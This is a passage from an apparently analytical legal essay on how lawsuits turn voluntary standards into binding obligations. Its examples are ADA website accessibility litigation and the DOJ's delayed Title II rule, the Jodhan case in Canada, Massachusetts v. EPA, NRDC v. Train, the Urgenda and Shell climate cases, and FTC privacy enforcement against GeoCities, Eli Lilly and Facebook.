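| Year | All federal courts | New York | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 814 | 335 | 325 | 9 |
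| 2018 | 2,258 | 1,564 | 576 | 10 |
| 2019 | 2,256 | 1,358 | 529 | 121 |
| 2020 | 2,523 | 1,694 | 302 | 223 |
| 2021 | 2,895 | 2,074 | 185 | 360 |
| 2022 | 3,255 | 2,560 | 310 | 126 |
| 2023 | 2,794 | 2,152 | 385 | 30 |
| 2024 | 2,452 | 1,564 | 470 | 3 |
| 2025 | 3,117 | 1,021 | 961 | 4 |

Launey and Vu attribute the near-disappearance of federal cases in California to rulings by federal and state appeal courts that the ADA does not cover online-only businesses, though plaintiffs still file many cases in California's state courts. In New York, federal judges have begun to demand more detail about how a website injured the plaintiff before accepting that the plaintiff has standing, and many plaintiffs have moved to state courts there too. Florida's figures were lowest in 2021, the year of the Winn-Dixie appeal, but they had already been falling for two years.

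The federal figures therefore understate the total. Level Access, a company that sells accessibility services, put the number of website suits in 2025 at more than 5,000, including those in state courts. Vu, Launey and Ryan (2026) counted ADA suits against businesses of every kind, including suits over physical barriers such as missing ramps. They found 5,006 in federal courts in the first half of 2026, compared with an average of 4,463 in the same months of the previous four years.

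There is much less evidence that this litigation improved websites. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, runs an automated test on the home pages of a million popular websites each year. It detected WCAG failures on 97.8% of them in 2019 and 94.8% in 2025, while the average number of errors per page fell from about 60 to 51. Plaintiffs filed more than 19,000 federal website suits from 2019 through 2025. The improvement is small, and the survey cannot establish what caused it. The survey covers websites worldwide, misses many barriers because the test is automated, and counts a page with one trivial fault as a failure.

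Many US city websites also still have accessibility barriers, according to a study by the compliance company Clym published in North Country Now's *Many big-city websites still have accessibility barriers as 2027 deadline nears* (2026). The study measured the websites only once, so it does not show whether they were improving.

The way these cases end may be part of the explanation. A private plaintiff who wins under Title III can obtain an injunction and legal fees but not damages, although some state laws allow them. Most businesses settle, and a settlement can pay the lawyers without making the website much more accessible. According to Blue Atlas Marketing's *After Fashion Nova*, the Justice Department urged a federal court in California in February 2026 to reject a proposed multi-million-dollar settlement between blind customers and the clothing retailer Fashion Nova.

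### A rule for governments, and its delay

The Department returned to the subject in March 2022, under the Biden administration, with guidance that repeated its view of the ADA and gave practical advice to governments and businesses, but set no binding technical standard. In August 2023 it proposed a rule for state and local governments only, and on 24 April 2024 it issued the final version. The rule requires their websites and apps to meet WCAG 2.1 at Level AA. Governments serving at least 50,000 people had until 24 April 2026 to comply, and smaller ones had until 26 April 2027.

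The rule gave governments the kind of technical standard that Domino's had wanted. It adopts the 2018 text of WCAG 2.1, so later revisions by the World Wide Web Consortium do not change the law. It exempts certain archived pages, old documents and old social media posts, and it lets a government use another method that works at least as well. Minor failures that do not affect anyone's access are not violations, and a government need not take steps that would impose an undue burden. Even so, a plaintiff suing under the rule can begin by pointing to a missing label or an unreadable form, rather than having to prove unequal access as the general duty requires.

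The Department of Justice estimated that its rule, *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability*, would affect about 110,000 websites and 8,800 apps. Using a 7% discount rate, it put the costs at $3.5 billion a year over ten years and the benefits at $5.0 billion.

On 20 April 2026, four days before the first deadline, the Department of Justice postponed both compliance dates by about a year, to 26 April 2027 for larger governments and 26 April 2028 for smaller ones. The Department explained in *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) that schools, universities and small governments had complained about costs and staff shortages, and that generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible material on a large scale. It also revived a version of the fair-notice argument. The rule fixes the text of WCAG 2.1, but that text links to explanatory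 pages that the Consortium can change at any time, which the Department said could expose governments to liability without proper notice.

The possibility of private lawsuits gave the Department another reason to postpone the rule. Private citizens can sue under Title II, so the Department could not protect governments simply by announcing that it would not enforce the deadline. It had to change the rule itself, which made the rule harder to abandon quietly.

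Despite the delay, the Department of Justice acknowledged that governments must still make their online services accessible under the ADA itself, so a blind resident can sue a city now on much the same basis as Robles sued Domino's. The Department also said it might propose changes to the rule's substance. Its 2024 analysis had estimated that the later dates would reduce the rule's net benefit from $1.5 billion to $1.3 billion a year. The Department now argued that the lower figure was more accurate, because many governments would have missed the original deadlines anyway.

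The National Federation of the Blind sued on 21 May 2026 in a federal court in Maryland. Its suit also covers the Department of Health and Human Services, which had set and then postponed similar deadlines for organisations it funds. One of the two main claims in National Federation of the Blind (2026) was that the agencies should have asked for public comments before changing the dates, as notice-and-comment rulemaking normally requires. The Justice Department had relied on an exception that lets agencies skip this step for good cause, saying that it had run out of time and that the public had already debated the dates. The Federation pointed out that two of the letters the Department cited as new information were dated May 2025, almost a year before the delay, and repeated objections from the original rulemaking.

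The other claim was that the agencies' reasons were too weak to support the decision. In one of the letters, associations of universities said their members were preparing to meet the deadlines, not that they would miss them. The Department also said it had overestimated how fast technology would advance, but the Federation replied that the 2024 rule had relied only on the existence of better tools than in 2010. The claim about public comments looks stronger, since eleven months is ample time to ask for them. The Department's best reply is that the delay relieved governments of a burden instead of imposing one, though that does little to help the disabled people who were relying on the original dates.

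The Federation asked the court to declare the delay unlawful and cancel it, according to Route Fifty's *Disability advocates sue over website accessibility delays* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, and the postponed dates were evidently still in force. Sims (2026) advised governments in November on how to meet them in *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement*, and Nordqvist (2026) gave the same dates on 28 November in *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software*. A ruling after April 2027 would come too late to move up larger governments' deadline, but it could still discourage another delay made in the same way.

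### Jodhan and a government's own standard

In Canada, by contrast, the federal government already had a technical standard for its own websites but was failing to apply it. In May 2000 the Treasury Board, which oversees federal administration, told departments to meet the two more important tiers of WCAG 1.0, with a deadline in 2001. The standard was mandatory within the government, but as an administrative policy it gave citizens no obvious right to sue.

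Donna Jodhan, a blind consultant and experienced computer user, could not apply for a federal job online without help from a sighted person. She also had trouble with pension information and could not complete the 2006 census online without expensive software. She asked the Federal Court to declare that the government had violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The Charter, which is part of the constitution, guarantees equal benefit of the law without discrimination based on disability.

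Judge Kelen agreed in November 2010. According to Nadon (2012) in *Attorney General of Canada v. Jodhan*, Kelen found that Jodhan's difficulties reflected a wider failure across many of the government's 106 departments and agencies. He declared that the government had breached the Charter by failing to monitor and ensure compliance with its 2001 standards. He gave it 15 months to comply with the Charter and kept the power to resume proceedings if it did not carry out his declarations properly.

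The office responsible for the standard helped departments apply it but did not check their websites, leaving compliance to the head of each department. The evidence made this lack of monitoring hard to excuse, because tools for building accessible pages and testing them automatically had been available for some time but the government did not use them consistently.

The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the central finding of discrimination in May 2012, so the government still had to correct the problem. But the court changed the order, most importantly by ending the judge's supervision. If departments failed to improve, Jodhan would now have to start new proceedings instead of returning to the same judge. While the appeal was pending, the Treasury Board had adopted a new standard requiring WCAG 2.0 at Level AA. The timing suggests that the case added pressure, but the government might have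 updated its standard anyway, since WCAG 2.0 had been available since 2008 and the government had helped develop it.

Jodhan had an advantage over Robles because the Canadian government had chosen the standard itself, so it could hardly complain that a court was imposing an unfamiliar private document on it. The precedent is limited, however, because it rests on a constitutional duty of governments. The Charter does not normally bind private companies, so a court could hold a company to its own accessibility policy only if neglecting that policy breached some other law.

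### How much the lawsuits explain

The US cases show that courts can enforce a general duty before a regulator writes a technical standard, and that they can use a private standard to do it. This contradicts the strongest version of the view that courts must wait for agencies. But these rulings bound individual companies, and private businesses still have no federal technical standard for their websites. After nearly two decades of litigation, courts still disagree about which businesses the duty covers. Critics of regulation by litigation predicted this kind of disagreement.

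It is much harder to credit lawsuits with the 2024 rule. No court ordered the Justice Department to write it, whereas judges in some climate cases have ordered regulators to reconsider. Litigation pressure alone also doesn't explain why the Department regulated governments and not businesses, since plaintiffs sued businesses thousands of times each year. Changes in political control explain the timing better. The project began under Obama, ended under the first Trump administration, resumed under Biden and was delayed under the second Trump administration.

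Still, litigation probably contributed to the rule. To explain why voluntary compliance had been inadequate, the Department of Justice cited five court decisions from 2017 to 2021 that treated government websites as subject to disability law. It also described its own settlements with transit authorities, universities and cities. Governments and businesses had asked for clearer requirements, and the Department listed a possible reduction in litigation among the rule's benefits. Court rulings made it easier to argue that the rule merely explained an existing duty, and settlements had given the Department years of practice in applying WCAG. Litigation is not needed to explain the choice of WCAG, since federal agencies already used it for their own websites and no other standard was as widely accepted.

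The Department's internal records from 2009 to 2024 could show how much private suits influenced its decisions. The most useful documents would be those showing why officials chose to regulate governments first and whether particular cases changed the rule's timing or content. If the Department had drafted much the same rule before the court rulings it cited, those rulings probably only helped to justify it.

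Researchers can more easily measure whether legal pressure improves websites. They could run the same tests repeatedly on businesses that plaintiffs had sued and on similar businesses that had not been sued. The new deadlines also offer a natural experiment. Cities just above and just below 50,000 people are alike in most respects and have had the same general duty for decades, but the larger ones must meet WCAG a year earlier. If the larger cities' websites improve sharply by April 2027 and the smaller cities' websites do not, the binding technical standard will have led to improvements that the general duty did not.

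## Environmental law: forcing a regulator to replace voluntary programmes with rules

No court ordered the US Justice Department to write its accessibility rule. Environmental law is a better test of whether a lawsuit can force an unwilling regulator to act, because pollution statutes often require the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate once it has found certain facts, and let outsiders sue when it doesn't. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA must set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in its administrator's judgment, contributes to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Welfare includes effects on weather and climate. A decision that a pollutant meets this test is called an endangerment finding.

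### A petition and a refusal

In October 1999, nineteen private organisations, including Greenpeace and several solar energy associations, petitioned EPA to regulate four greenhouse gases from new vehicles. EPA's general counsel had concluded in 1998 that the Clean Air Act covered carbon dioxide, and his successor had told a congressional committee the same thing two weeks before the petition, but neither had said that EPA would use the power. The agency waited fifteen months before asking for public comments, received more than 50,000, and refused the petition in September 2003, under President George W. Bush.

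EPA gave two reasons, which the US Supreme Court later set out in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007). One was that the agency had no power to act. Congress had considered binding limits on carbon dioxide in 1990 and decided against them, and EPA thought the subject was too important for Congress to have given it that power through general wording written decades earlier.

EPA's other reason was that regulation would be unwise even if the Act allowed it. The agency pointed to remaining scientific uncertainty and called vehicle standards a "piecemeal approach". It preferred the president's plan of more research, support for new technology and programmes that encouraged companies to reduce emissions voluntarily. It was therefore using non-binding measures as a reason not to adopt binding ones. It also worried that regulating at home would leave the president with less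 to offer developing countries in negotiations.

Twelve states joined the challenge to this refusal. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to national air pollution rules, ruled for EPA two to one in 2005. One judge in the majority thought EPA could take policy into account as well as science. The other thought the plaintiffs lacked standing, because global warming was "harmful to humanity at large" and they had not shown any injury particular to themselves.

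### What the Supreme Court required

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in April 2007 by five votes to four. It based standing on Massachusetts alone, since one plaintiff with standing is enough. The state owned much of the coastal land at risk. Global sea levels had risen by 10 to 20 centimetres in the twentieth century, and the state presented evidence, which EPA did not contest, that the sea had already begun to cover some of its land.

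EPA replied that American vehicles contributed too little to the problem for standards to help, particularly as emissions from China and India were growing. The Court answered that agencies rarely solve large problems in one step, and that a plaintiff needs only a remedy that would reduce the risk. It also gave weight to Massachusetts being a state, because states cannot negotiate emissions treaties and have largely surrendered control over vehicle emissions to the federal government. Congress had also given them a right to challenge EPA's refusals in court. Other plaintiffs would find this reasoning difficult to use, and the Congressional Research Service (2014) found that the ruling on standing had generally not helped private plaintiffs in later cases.

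The Court then held that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under the Act's very broad definition, and so rejected EPA's first reason. The second reason was harder to reject, because the Act leaves the decision to the administrator's "judgment". But the majority read this as a judgment only about the scientific question of whether the pollutant contributes to dangerous pollution. EPA could decline to regulate if it found that greenhouse gases did not contribute to climate change, or if it reasonably explained why it could not or would not decide. Voluntary programmes and foreign negotiations had no bearing on the scientific question, so EPA could not rely on them. Uncertainty would be a valid reason only if it was so great that the agency could not form a judgment, and EPA had not said that it was.

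In his dissent, Justice Scalia identified the weakest point in this argument: the Act specifies what EPA must do once it has made a judgment, but not when it must make one or which reasons for waiting are acceptable. The majority in effect supplied that rule. Without it, an agency could avoid any mandatory duty of this kind by never looking at the evidence.

The Court did not order EPA to regulate. As the Congressional Research Service explained, the agency could still find that greenhouse gases endangered the public, find that they did not, or conclude that the science was too uncertain to decide. But most observers thought that only the first option would survive another lawsuit. The ruling was effective because the science was already strong and the statute made all other considerations irrelevant. If Congress had written that EPA "may" regulate where it considers this appropriate, voluntary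 programmes would have been an acceptable reason to wait.

### The finding and its repeal

Under Bush, EPA drafted a finding that greenhouse gases endangered public welfare and emailed it to the White House in December 2007, but officials there declined to open the message. The agency published a request for comments in July 2008 instead. It made the endangerment finding in December 2009, almost a year after Barack Obama took office and ten years after the petition. In 2010 it issued the first greenhouse gas standards for cars, which covered model years 2012 to 2016. It later used the finding to support limits on other sources, including power plants.

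This order of events supports Rosenberg's sceptical argument that courts need political support to produce change. The agency lost in court, delayed for the rest of that presidency, and acted once a president who wanted the rule was in office. But besides giving willing officials political cover, the ruling settled that EPA had the power to act at a time when Congress could not agree on a climate law. Obama's EPA could have abandoned the 2003 interpretation without the ruling, but it would have had to defend its new reading against industry lawsuits without a precedent to support it. When companies and some states challenged the finding, the D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2012, relying heavily on the 2007 decision.

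The later history of the vehicle standards is the best evidence for Rosenberg's argument. The first Trump administration weakened the standards in 2020, and the Biden administration strengthened them in 2021 and again in 2024. On the first day of his second term in 2025, Trump ordered agencies to review rules that burdened energy production. In February 2026 EPA rescinded the endangerment finding and, with it, the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles.

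EPA returned to its 2003 argument that the Act gives it no power over global climate change. It also argued that vehicle standards would be futile because they would make too little difference. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2007 when deciding whether Massachusetts could sue, but it did not decide whether EPA may refuse to regulate because the benefit would be small. The agency may also hope for a more sympathetic Court. All five justices in the 2007 majority have left, while three of the four dissenters, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Thomas and Alito, were still there in October 2026.

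The first opponents sued on 18 February, and dozens more followed. One of their complaints is about procedure. EPA's proposed repeal based the futility argument on a draft report by a group of scientists sceptical of mainstream climate research, but the final rule used a new analysis. The challengers say in a motion that this analysis depended on methods and data that EPA had never disclosed (quoted in Menton, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*). If they are right, the public had no chance to comment on one of EPA's main reasons, and the court could send the rule back to EPA without deciding what the Clean Air Act means.

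The case has moved slowly. In April the D.C. Circuit set deadlines for preliminary motions but not for the main arguments. Challengers asked the court to suspend the repeal during the case, and in late July about twenty states, several cities and environmental groups asked for a thirty-day pause so that EPA could redo its analysis. Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) reported on 15 August that the court had not decided the motions or scheduled the main arguments, which makes a final ruling before 2027 unlikely.

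In *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, suspects the judges of stalling and suggests that the delay might allow a Democratic president to undo the repeal in 2029. There is no direct evidence of that motive, but he is right that the timing matters. If the case is still undecided in 2029, a new administration could withdraw the repeal and start again. But if the Supreme Court has by then agreed with EPA that the Act does not cover climate change, no future president could restore the standards without Congress.

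Even so, the standards applied to more than a decade of new cars, and EPA needed a year of notice-and-comment rulemaking to remove them, whereas the president could have ended a voluntary programme within a day. Courts also sometimes uphold a finished rule that the current government no longer wants. In June 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld a Biden-era limit on soot and refused the Trump administration's request to cancel it, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*. Administrations can repeal rules that a court has pushed an agency into making, but they have to go through rulemaking and defend their reasons.

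### A settlement that became a statute

A lawsuit over water pollution in the 1970s had a more lasting result. The Clean Water Act of 1972 gave EPA ninety days to publish a list of toxic pollutants and a short period after that to limit each one. EPA listed only nine and missed its deadlines for those. The task was difficult partly because the Act required EPA to work out a safe level for each pollutant separately and defend it at a formal hearing. The environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and several others sued the agency and its administrator, Russell Train.

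In June 1976 a federal judge approved a consent order settling *NRDC v. Train*. It listed 65 toxic pollutants or families of pollutants, named 21 industries, and set a timetable for factories to comply by mid-1983. It also changed how EPA would set limits. EPA would require factories to match what the best available treatment technology in their industry could achieve, which was much easier to prove than a safe level for each chemical.

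NRDC was in a stronger position than the petitioners of 1999 because the statute set deadlines. Congress had given EPA no right to wait, so the judge did not need to decide whether the agency had good reasons for waiting. EPA also had an obvious motive to settle, because the alternative was a court order to use a method it had found almost unworkable.

Congress then wrote the list of 65 into the Clean Water Act in 1977, so no later administration could remove the programme simply by changing policy. EPA divided the list into 129 individual chemicals and reduced the number to 126 in 1981. The resulting limits went into the permits that individual factories need to operate. The litigation's success depended on Congress, as Rosenberg would expect, but in this case Congress was following the settlement.

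Critics of regulation by litigation can also object that an agency and its opponents negotiated national priorities in private. Companies argued that the order unlawfully restricted EPA's discretion. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in 1983, mainly because the settlement determined which subjects EPA had to consider and when, but left the content of each rule to notice-and-comment rulemaking. That answer is reasonable for the individual limits but less satisfactory for the list, which the parties had put together quickly from limited data. EPA has added nothing to the list since, although industry now uses many chemicals that were rare or unknown in 1976. EPA kept to the timetable less closely than to the list, and did not issue the main rule for organic chemical manufacturers until 1987.

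Law360's *DC Circ. To Decide If EPA Needs Stricter Incineration Rules* describes a pending case in which two environmental groups say EPA has refused for 25 years to set standards the Clean Air Act requires for some types of incinerator.

### Urgenda and a government's own target

The American cases obliged an agency to make a decision or meet a timetable, whereas Dutch judges told their government how much to reduce emissions. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order, won by the environmental foundation Urgenda, requiring the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by the end of 2020.

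No Dutch statute contained the 25% target, so the court began with the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which require a state to do its part against dangerous climate change. It measured that part by the international consensus that industrialised countries should reduce emissions by 25% to 40% by 2020. It chose the bottom of the range, which was also consistent with what the state itself considered necessary for 2030 and 2050. The government had earlier aimed for 30% by 2020 and could not explain convincingly why less had become acceptable, which made it harder to argue that the judges had invented the target.

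The Netherlands reached about 25% in 2020, helped considerably by the pandemic. The government had also closed a coal power station early to meet the order, so the ruling itself had some effect.

A newer case concerns Bonaire, a Caribbean island that is part of the Netherlands. In January 2026 a court in The Hague held that Dutch climate policy was inadequate, as Greenpeace Nederland's *Historic victory* (2026) announced the same day. The judges gave the state eighteen months to set binding emissions targets for the whole economy. They drew on a 2025 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice, although that opinion is not itself binding, as the Asser Institute's *Climate obligations are now enforceable* (2026) points out. The state appealed and asked to suspend work on the targets during the appeal. On 24 November the appeal court refused, except for aviation and shipping, according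 to Dagblad010's *Hof* (2026).

### Shell and the unwritten duty of care

Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, tried to use Urgenda's approach against a company. In 2019 it and several other groups sued Shell, which then had its headquarters in The Hague. They relied on an article of the Dutch Civil Code that makes it unlawful to act "in conflict with what is generally accepted according to unwritten law" (translation from Kampourakis 2021, *The Power of Open Norms*). This standard is even more general than the duty of equal access in the disability cases, and a judge has to look elsewhere to find out what it requires.

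In May 2021, The Hague District Court relied mainly on soft law in its decision on Shell (*The verdict*, 2021). Its most important source was the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The judges acknowledged that the Principles create no binding obligations but used them as evidence of what the world generally expects of companies. Shell had said on its website that it supported the Principles, but the court considered this irrelevant because governments and institutions had endorsed them so widely. A company therefore could not avoid the duty by making no such promise, as it usually can under the law of deception.

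The court reached its order in four steps:

- Under the Guiding Principles, companies should prevent or reduce harm to human rights throughout their business, including harm connected with their products. Dangerous climate change threatens the human rights of people in the Netherlands.
- Shell is therefore partly responsible for the emissions of customers who burn its oil and gas. These made up about 85% of the group's total.
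- According to the UN's climate science panel, a net reduction of 45% in global carbon dioxide emissions between 2010 and 2030 would give a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C.
- As a very large emitter, Shell should reduce its own total by a net 45% by 2030, measured from 2019.

The court required Shell to achieve this result for its own companies' emissions, and to make a serious effort to achieve it for those of its suppliers and customers. The fourth step is the doubtful one. The judges accepted that the scientific scenarios were global and did not set out what individual companies should do. They still applied the global average to Shell, reasoning that each company should do its part and that much could be expected of a company this size.

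The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) removed this step in November 2024 but kept most of the rest. It agreed that Shell has a legal duty to limit its emissions, and that soft law such as the Guiding Principles helps to define that duty. Shell had argued that only legislators could impose such a duty and that EU climate laws already covered the subject. The court replied that those laws were not meant to be exhaustive, so a company that obeyed them all might still have to do more. However, it did not set a percentage by which Shell must reduce its emissions, and it dismissed the claim.

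The court rejected the claim about emissions from Shell's own operations because of a voluntary commitment. Shell had set itself a target of cutting these emissions by 50% between 2016 and 2030, equivalent to 48% from 2019, which was slightly more than Milieudefensie wanted. By the end of 2023 it had achieved 31%. A Dutch court will order a company to obey the law in future only if a breach is likely, and here it was not. Milieudefensie objected that Shell had weakened its targets before, but the judges gave more weight to its concrete plans and its progress so far. A voluntary target can therefore protect a company from a binding one, at least while the company is on course to meet it.

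The court could not settle on a percentage by which Shell should cut its customers' emissions. The 45% figure is an average, which leaves room for some industries and countries to do more and others less. The court gave the example of a factory that stops burning coal and buys gas from Shell, which raises Shell's reported emissions but may lower the world's. The judges then looked for a figure specific to oil and gas, and found that the experts disagreed widely. Even on Milieudefensie's own recalculation, the estimates ranged from 28.5% to 51.7% for oil and from 30.1% to 50.5% for gas. The International Energy Agency had changed its projection for oil from about 35% to 28% in two years. The court was unwilling to turn a forecast into "a legally binding standard for a specific company", which was never the forecast's purpose. It also accepted that if Shell sold less fuel, other companies might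 sell more.

The judges said that Shell's planned investments in new oil and gas fields "may be at odds with" its duty, but nobody had asked them to rule on that. Milieudefensie has since begun a second case against Shell. The law firm Loyens & Loeff, in *Background of the Shell litigation*, sees it as part of a trend towards demanding specific conduct from companies instead of an overall result. That makes sense after the 2024 judgment, because a court can decide whether a company should open a new field without first choosing a percentage for emissions cuts.

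The first case is now before the Dutch Supreme Court, which held a hearing on 22 May 2026. Shell again argued that lawmakers, not courts, should set limits on a company (Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions*, 2026). Milieudefensie (2026) argued that the duty must come with a figure, which should be 45%. An independent adviser to the court still has to give an opinion, and Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027.

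Courts elsewhere are divided. Chambers also reports that in May 2026 Germany's highest civil court refused to take on this role in cases against BMW and Mercedes-Benz. A month later, a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from customers burning its oil and gas (Sarliève 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). The French plaintiffs had an advantage over the Dutch and German ones because a 2017 statute already required large French companies to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious environmental harm. The judges could therefore ask whether the plan was adequate instead of building a duty from general principles.

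In the United States, companies argue that federal law preempts such claims. Local governments in Colorado, including Boulder, are suing ExxonMobil and Suncor under state law for the costs of adapting to climate change. The Supreme Court heard arguments in October 2026 on whether federal law preempts the case (Donovan, 2026, *Big Oil on Trial*). Only eight justices are taking part, and a tie would let the suit continue without setting a national precedent. The repeal of the endangerment finding has given the local governments a new argument, because it is harder to argue that the Clean Air Act displaces state law on greenhouse gases if the Act doesn't cover them.

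### What a successful case needs

A suit against a regulator depends most on whether the statute imposes a mandatory duty with a clear trigger. The Clean Air Act made the duty to regulate depend only on danger, and the Clean Water Act set deadlines. When a statute merely permits an agency to act, courts usually accept its decision not to. The Justice Department had no comparable duty to adopt a technical standard for websites, which helps explain why it could abandon its first attempt without losing a lawsuit.

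The scientific precision a plaintiff needs depends on what it wants. Massachusetts was asking EPA to reconsider, so it needed only enough evidence to make a refusal look unreasonable. Urgenda wanted a specific emissions target, and scientists and governments had already accepted a range for countries like the Netherlands. Milieudefensie also wanted a specific target, but the accepted figure was for the whole world. The parties in *NRDC v. Train* avoided the problem by agreeing on a list of pollutants and measuring factories against the best technology already in use.

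The plaintiff must also have standing. Massachusetts had it because it had a coastline to protect and because US courts give states special consideration. Standing is easier to establish under Dutch law, which lets an association sue on behalf of many people with similar interests. But the judges let Milieudefensie represent only the residents of the Netherlands, because they found that the interests of the world's population differ too much for one case.

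These conditions explain when plaintiffs win better than they explain how long a victory lasts. Massachusetts v. EPA met all of them, but its gains still depended on who was president. The toxic pollutant list survived every change of government for half a century, largely because Congress put it in the statute within eighteen months of the settlement. Congress never did the same for greenhouse gas standards on vehicles, so EPA could repeal them without its approval.

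## Data protection: holding companies to their published promises

Shell's voluntary target helped the company in court because the judges expected Shell to meet it. US privacy law has dealt mostly with companies that broke their promises, and it shows how a voluntary promise can become enforceable. In the 1990s no general federal law required commercial websites to have a privacy policy, and a 1998 FTC survey found that only 14% of them told visitors anything about how they used personal information. The FTC had little basis for accusing the others of deception, but it could hold companies to the promises they published under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Section 5 is also the basis of the FTC's current investigation of AI developers and its draft policy statement on AI.

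### The tests for deception and unfairness

The Act does not define deception. In a policy statement addressed to a congressional committee, the FTC (1983) drew three elements from earlier decisions:

- **Likely to mislead.** There must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers. The FTC need not show that it actually misled anyone.
- **Reasonable consumer.** The FTC considers how a consumer acting reasonably would understand it. If the company is addressing a particular group, such as children or doctors, the FTC takes the position of a reasonable member of that group.
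- **Material.** It must be likely to affect what consumers choose or do about the product.

Companies are not liable for foolish misunderstandings. An American baker can sell "Danish pastry" even if a few customers believe that it all comes from Denmark. But if reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false meaning. Accurate fine print may not correct a misleading headline. The FTC generally ignores obvious exaggeration, but it made an exception for a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle" because the seller's other inflated claims made customers more likely to believe the phrase.

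Materiality is usually easy to establish when the company has put its promise in writing. The FTC presumes that express claims matter to customers, since a business would not otherwise make them. It also treats claims as material if they significantly involve health or safety. None of the three elements of deception concerns the company's motives, so an honest mistake can be deceptive.

A practice can be unfair even if the company made no promise about it. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. The test is strict because the FTC once overreached. In 1978 it tried to use a looser version to ban all advertising aimed at children, and Congress responded by cutting off the agency's funds for several days. The FTC narrowed the test in 1980, and Congress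 later wrote the new version into the Act.

### From privacy policy to consent order

The FTC's first internet privacy case was against GeoCities, which hosted its members' personal web pages and was one of the most popular websites of the late 1990s. Its sign-up form included optional questions about income, education, marital status, occupation and interests. GeoCities told new members it would not release these answers without their permission. The FTC alleged that outside marketers received the answers anyway and used them to target members.

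GeoCities agreed to settle in August 1998 without admitting that it had broken the law. The FTC's final order, *In the Matter of GeoCities* (1999), prohibited the company from misrepresenting why it collected personal information. It also imposed duties that GeoCities had never promised. The company had to post a prominent privacy notice, which the FTC described in the Federal Register (1998) as "fencing-in", a precaution against future violations. It also had to obtain parents' consent before collecting information from children aged 12 or under.

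The settlement's parental consent requirement matched the internet industry's own guidelines, so it made an optional standard compulsory for one company, much as accessibility guidelines became compulsory for Target. In October 1998 Congress passed a statute requiring parental consent at children's websites generally. The FTC had asked Congress for such a law before announcing the settlement, so there is little reason to credit the settlement for the statute.

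GeoCities had broken a specific promise, whereas the drug company Eli Lilly had given only a general assurance. Lilly ran an email service, promoted on its website for the antidepressant Prozac, that reminded subscribers to take or refill their medication. In June 2001 an employee announced the end of the service in a message that showed all 669 subscribers' addresses to every recipient. Lilly had written in its privacy policies that it "respects the privacy of visitors to its Web sites". The FTC interpreted this and similar statements as a claim that Lilly took appropriate steps to protect personal information. It called the claim deceptive because Lilly had not properly trained or supervised the employee and had not checked the new program that sent the message.

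These failures also violated several of Lilly's own written security procedures, which made it harder for the company to argue that it had done enough. California Healthline's *FTC Settles with Eli Lilly Over E-Mail Privacy Violation Charges* reported that this was the first time the FTC had pursued an unintentional breach of a website's privacy policy. Lilly paid no fine, but it had to set up a security programme, make staff responsible for it, and review it in writing every year. Vague wording therefore did not protect the company, although the FTC's interpretation was easier to defend because the accident was obvious and involved medical information.

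### Facebook's $5 billion penalty

The FTC (2011) said that Facebook had broken several promises to its users. Facebook had told them that they could limit what they shared to "Friends Only", but apps that their friends used could still obtain the information. The FTC also said that Facebook had shared personal information with advertisers after promising not to, had left photographs in deleted accounts accessible after saying that nobody could see them, and had claimed to certify the security of some apps without doing so.

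Facebook settled without admitting a violation or paying a penalty. The order, which became final in August 2012, barred it from misrepresenting the privacy of users' information and required it to get their express consent before overriding their privacy settings. An outside auditor had to assess its privacy programme every two years for twenty years. The FTC cannot normally fine a company for a first deception, so the main change was that if Facebook deceived users again, it could be fined up to $16,000 for each violation of the order.

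According to the FTC (2019), Facebook soon violated the order. Four months after the order became final, Facebook removed the warning on its main privacy settings page that friends' apps could collect a user's information, but the apps kept collecting it. In April 2014 it announced that it would stop letting developers collect information about their users' friends. The FTC alleged that some developers could still do so until at least June 2018.

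To settle these charges, Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year. The FTC said this was almost twenty times the largest earlier privacy or data security penalty worldwide. A large user base makes penalties of this size possible. At $16,000 per violation, $5 billion represents 312,500 violations, and more than 185 million people in the United States and Canada were using Facebook every day. It was uncertain how a court would have counted the violations, which gave both sides a reason to settle.

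Facebook also had to form an independent privacy committee of its board, give the outside assessor more power to investigate, and review the privacy risks of each new product before launching it. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance personally and faced civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. AI developers accepted external auditors and board committees voluntarily in the 2026 White House accord, but Facebook faces penalties if it neglects its own.

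Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, which also needed a judge's approval. EPIC's *Court Approves FTC-Facebook Deal, But Says Data Protection Laws Need Updating* (2020) reported that Judge Timothy Kelly called Facebook's alleged conduct "unscrupulous" and said he might have chosen different remedies. He approved the deal anyway because he felt bound to defer to the government. In a passage quoted by PYMNTS, he wrote that concerns about whether the law was strong enough were "largely for Congress".

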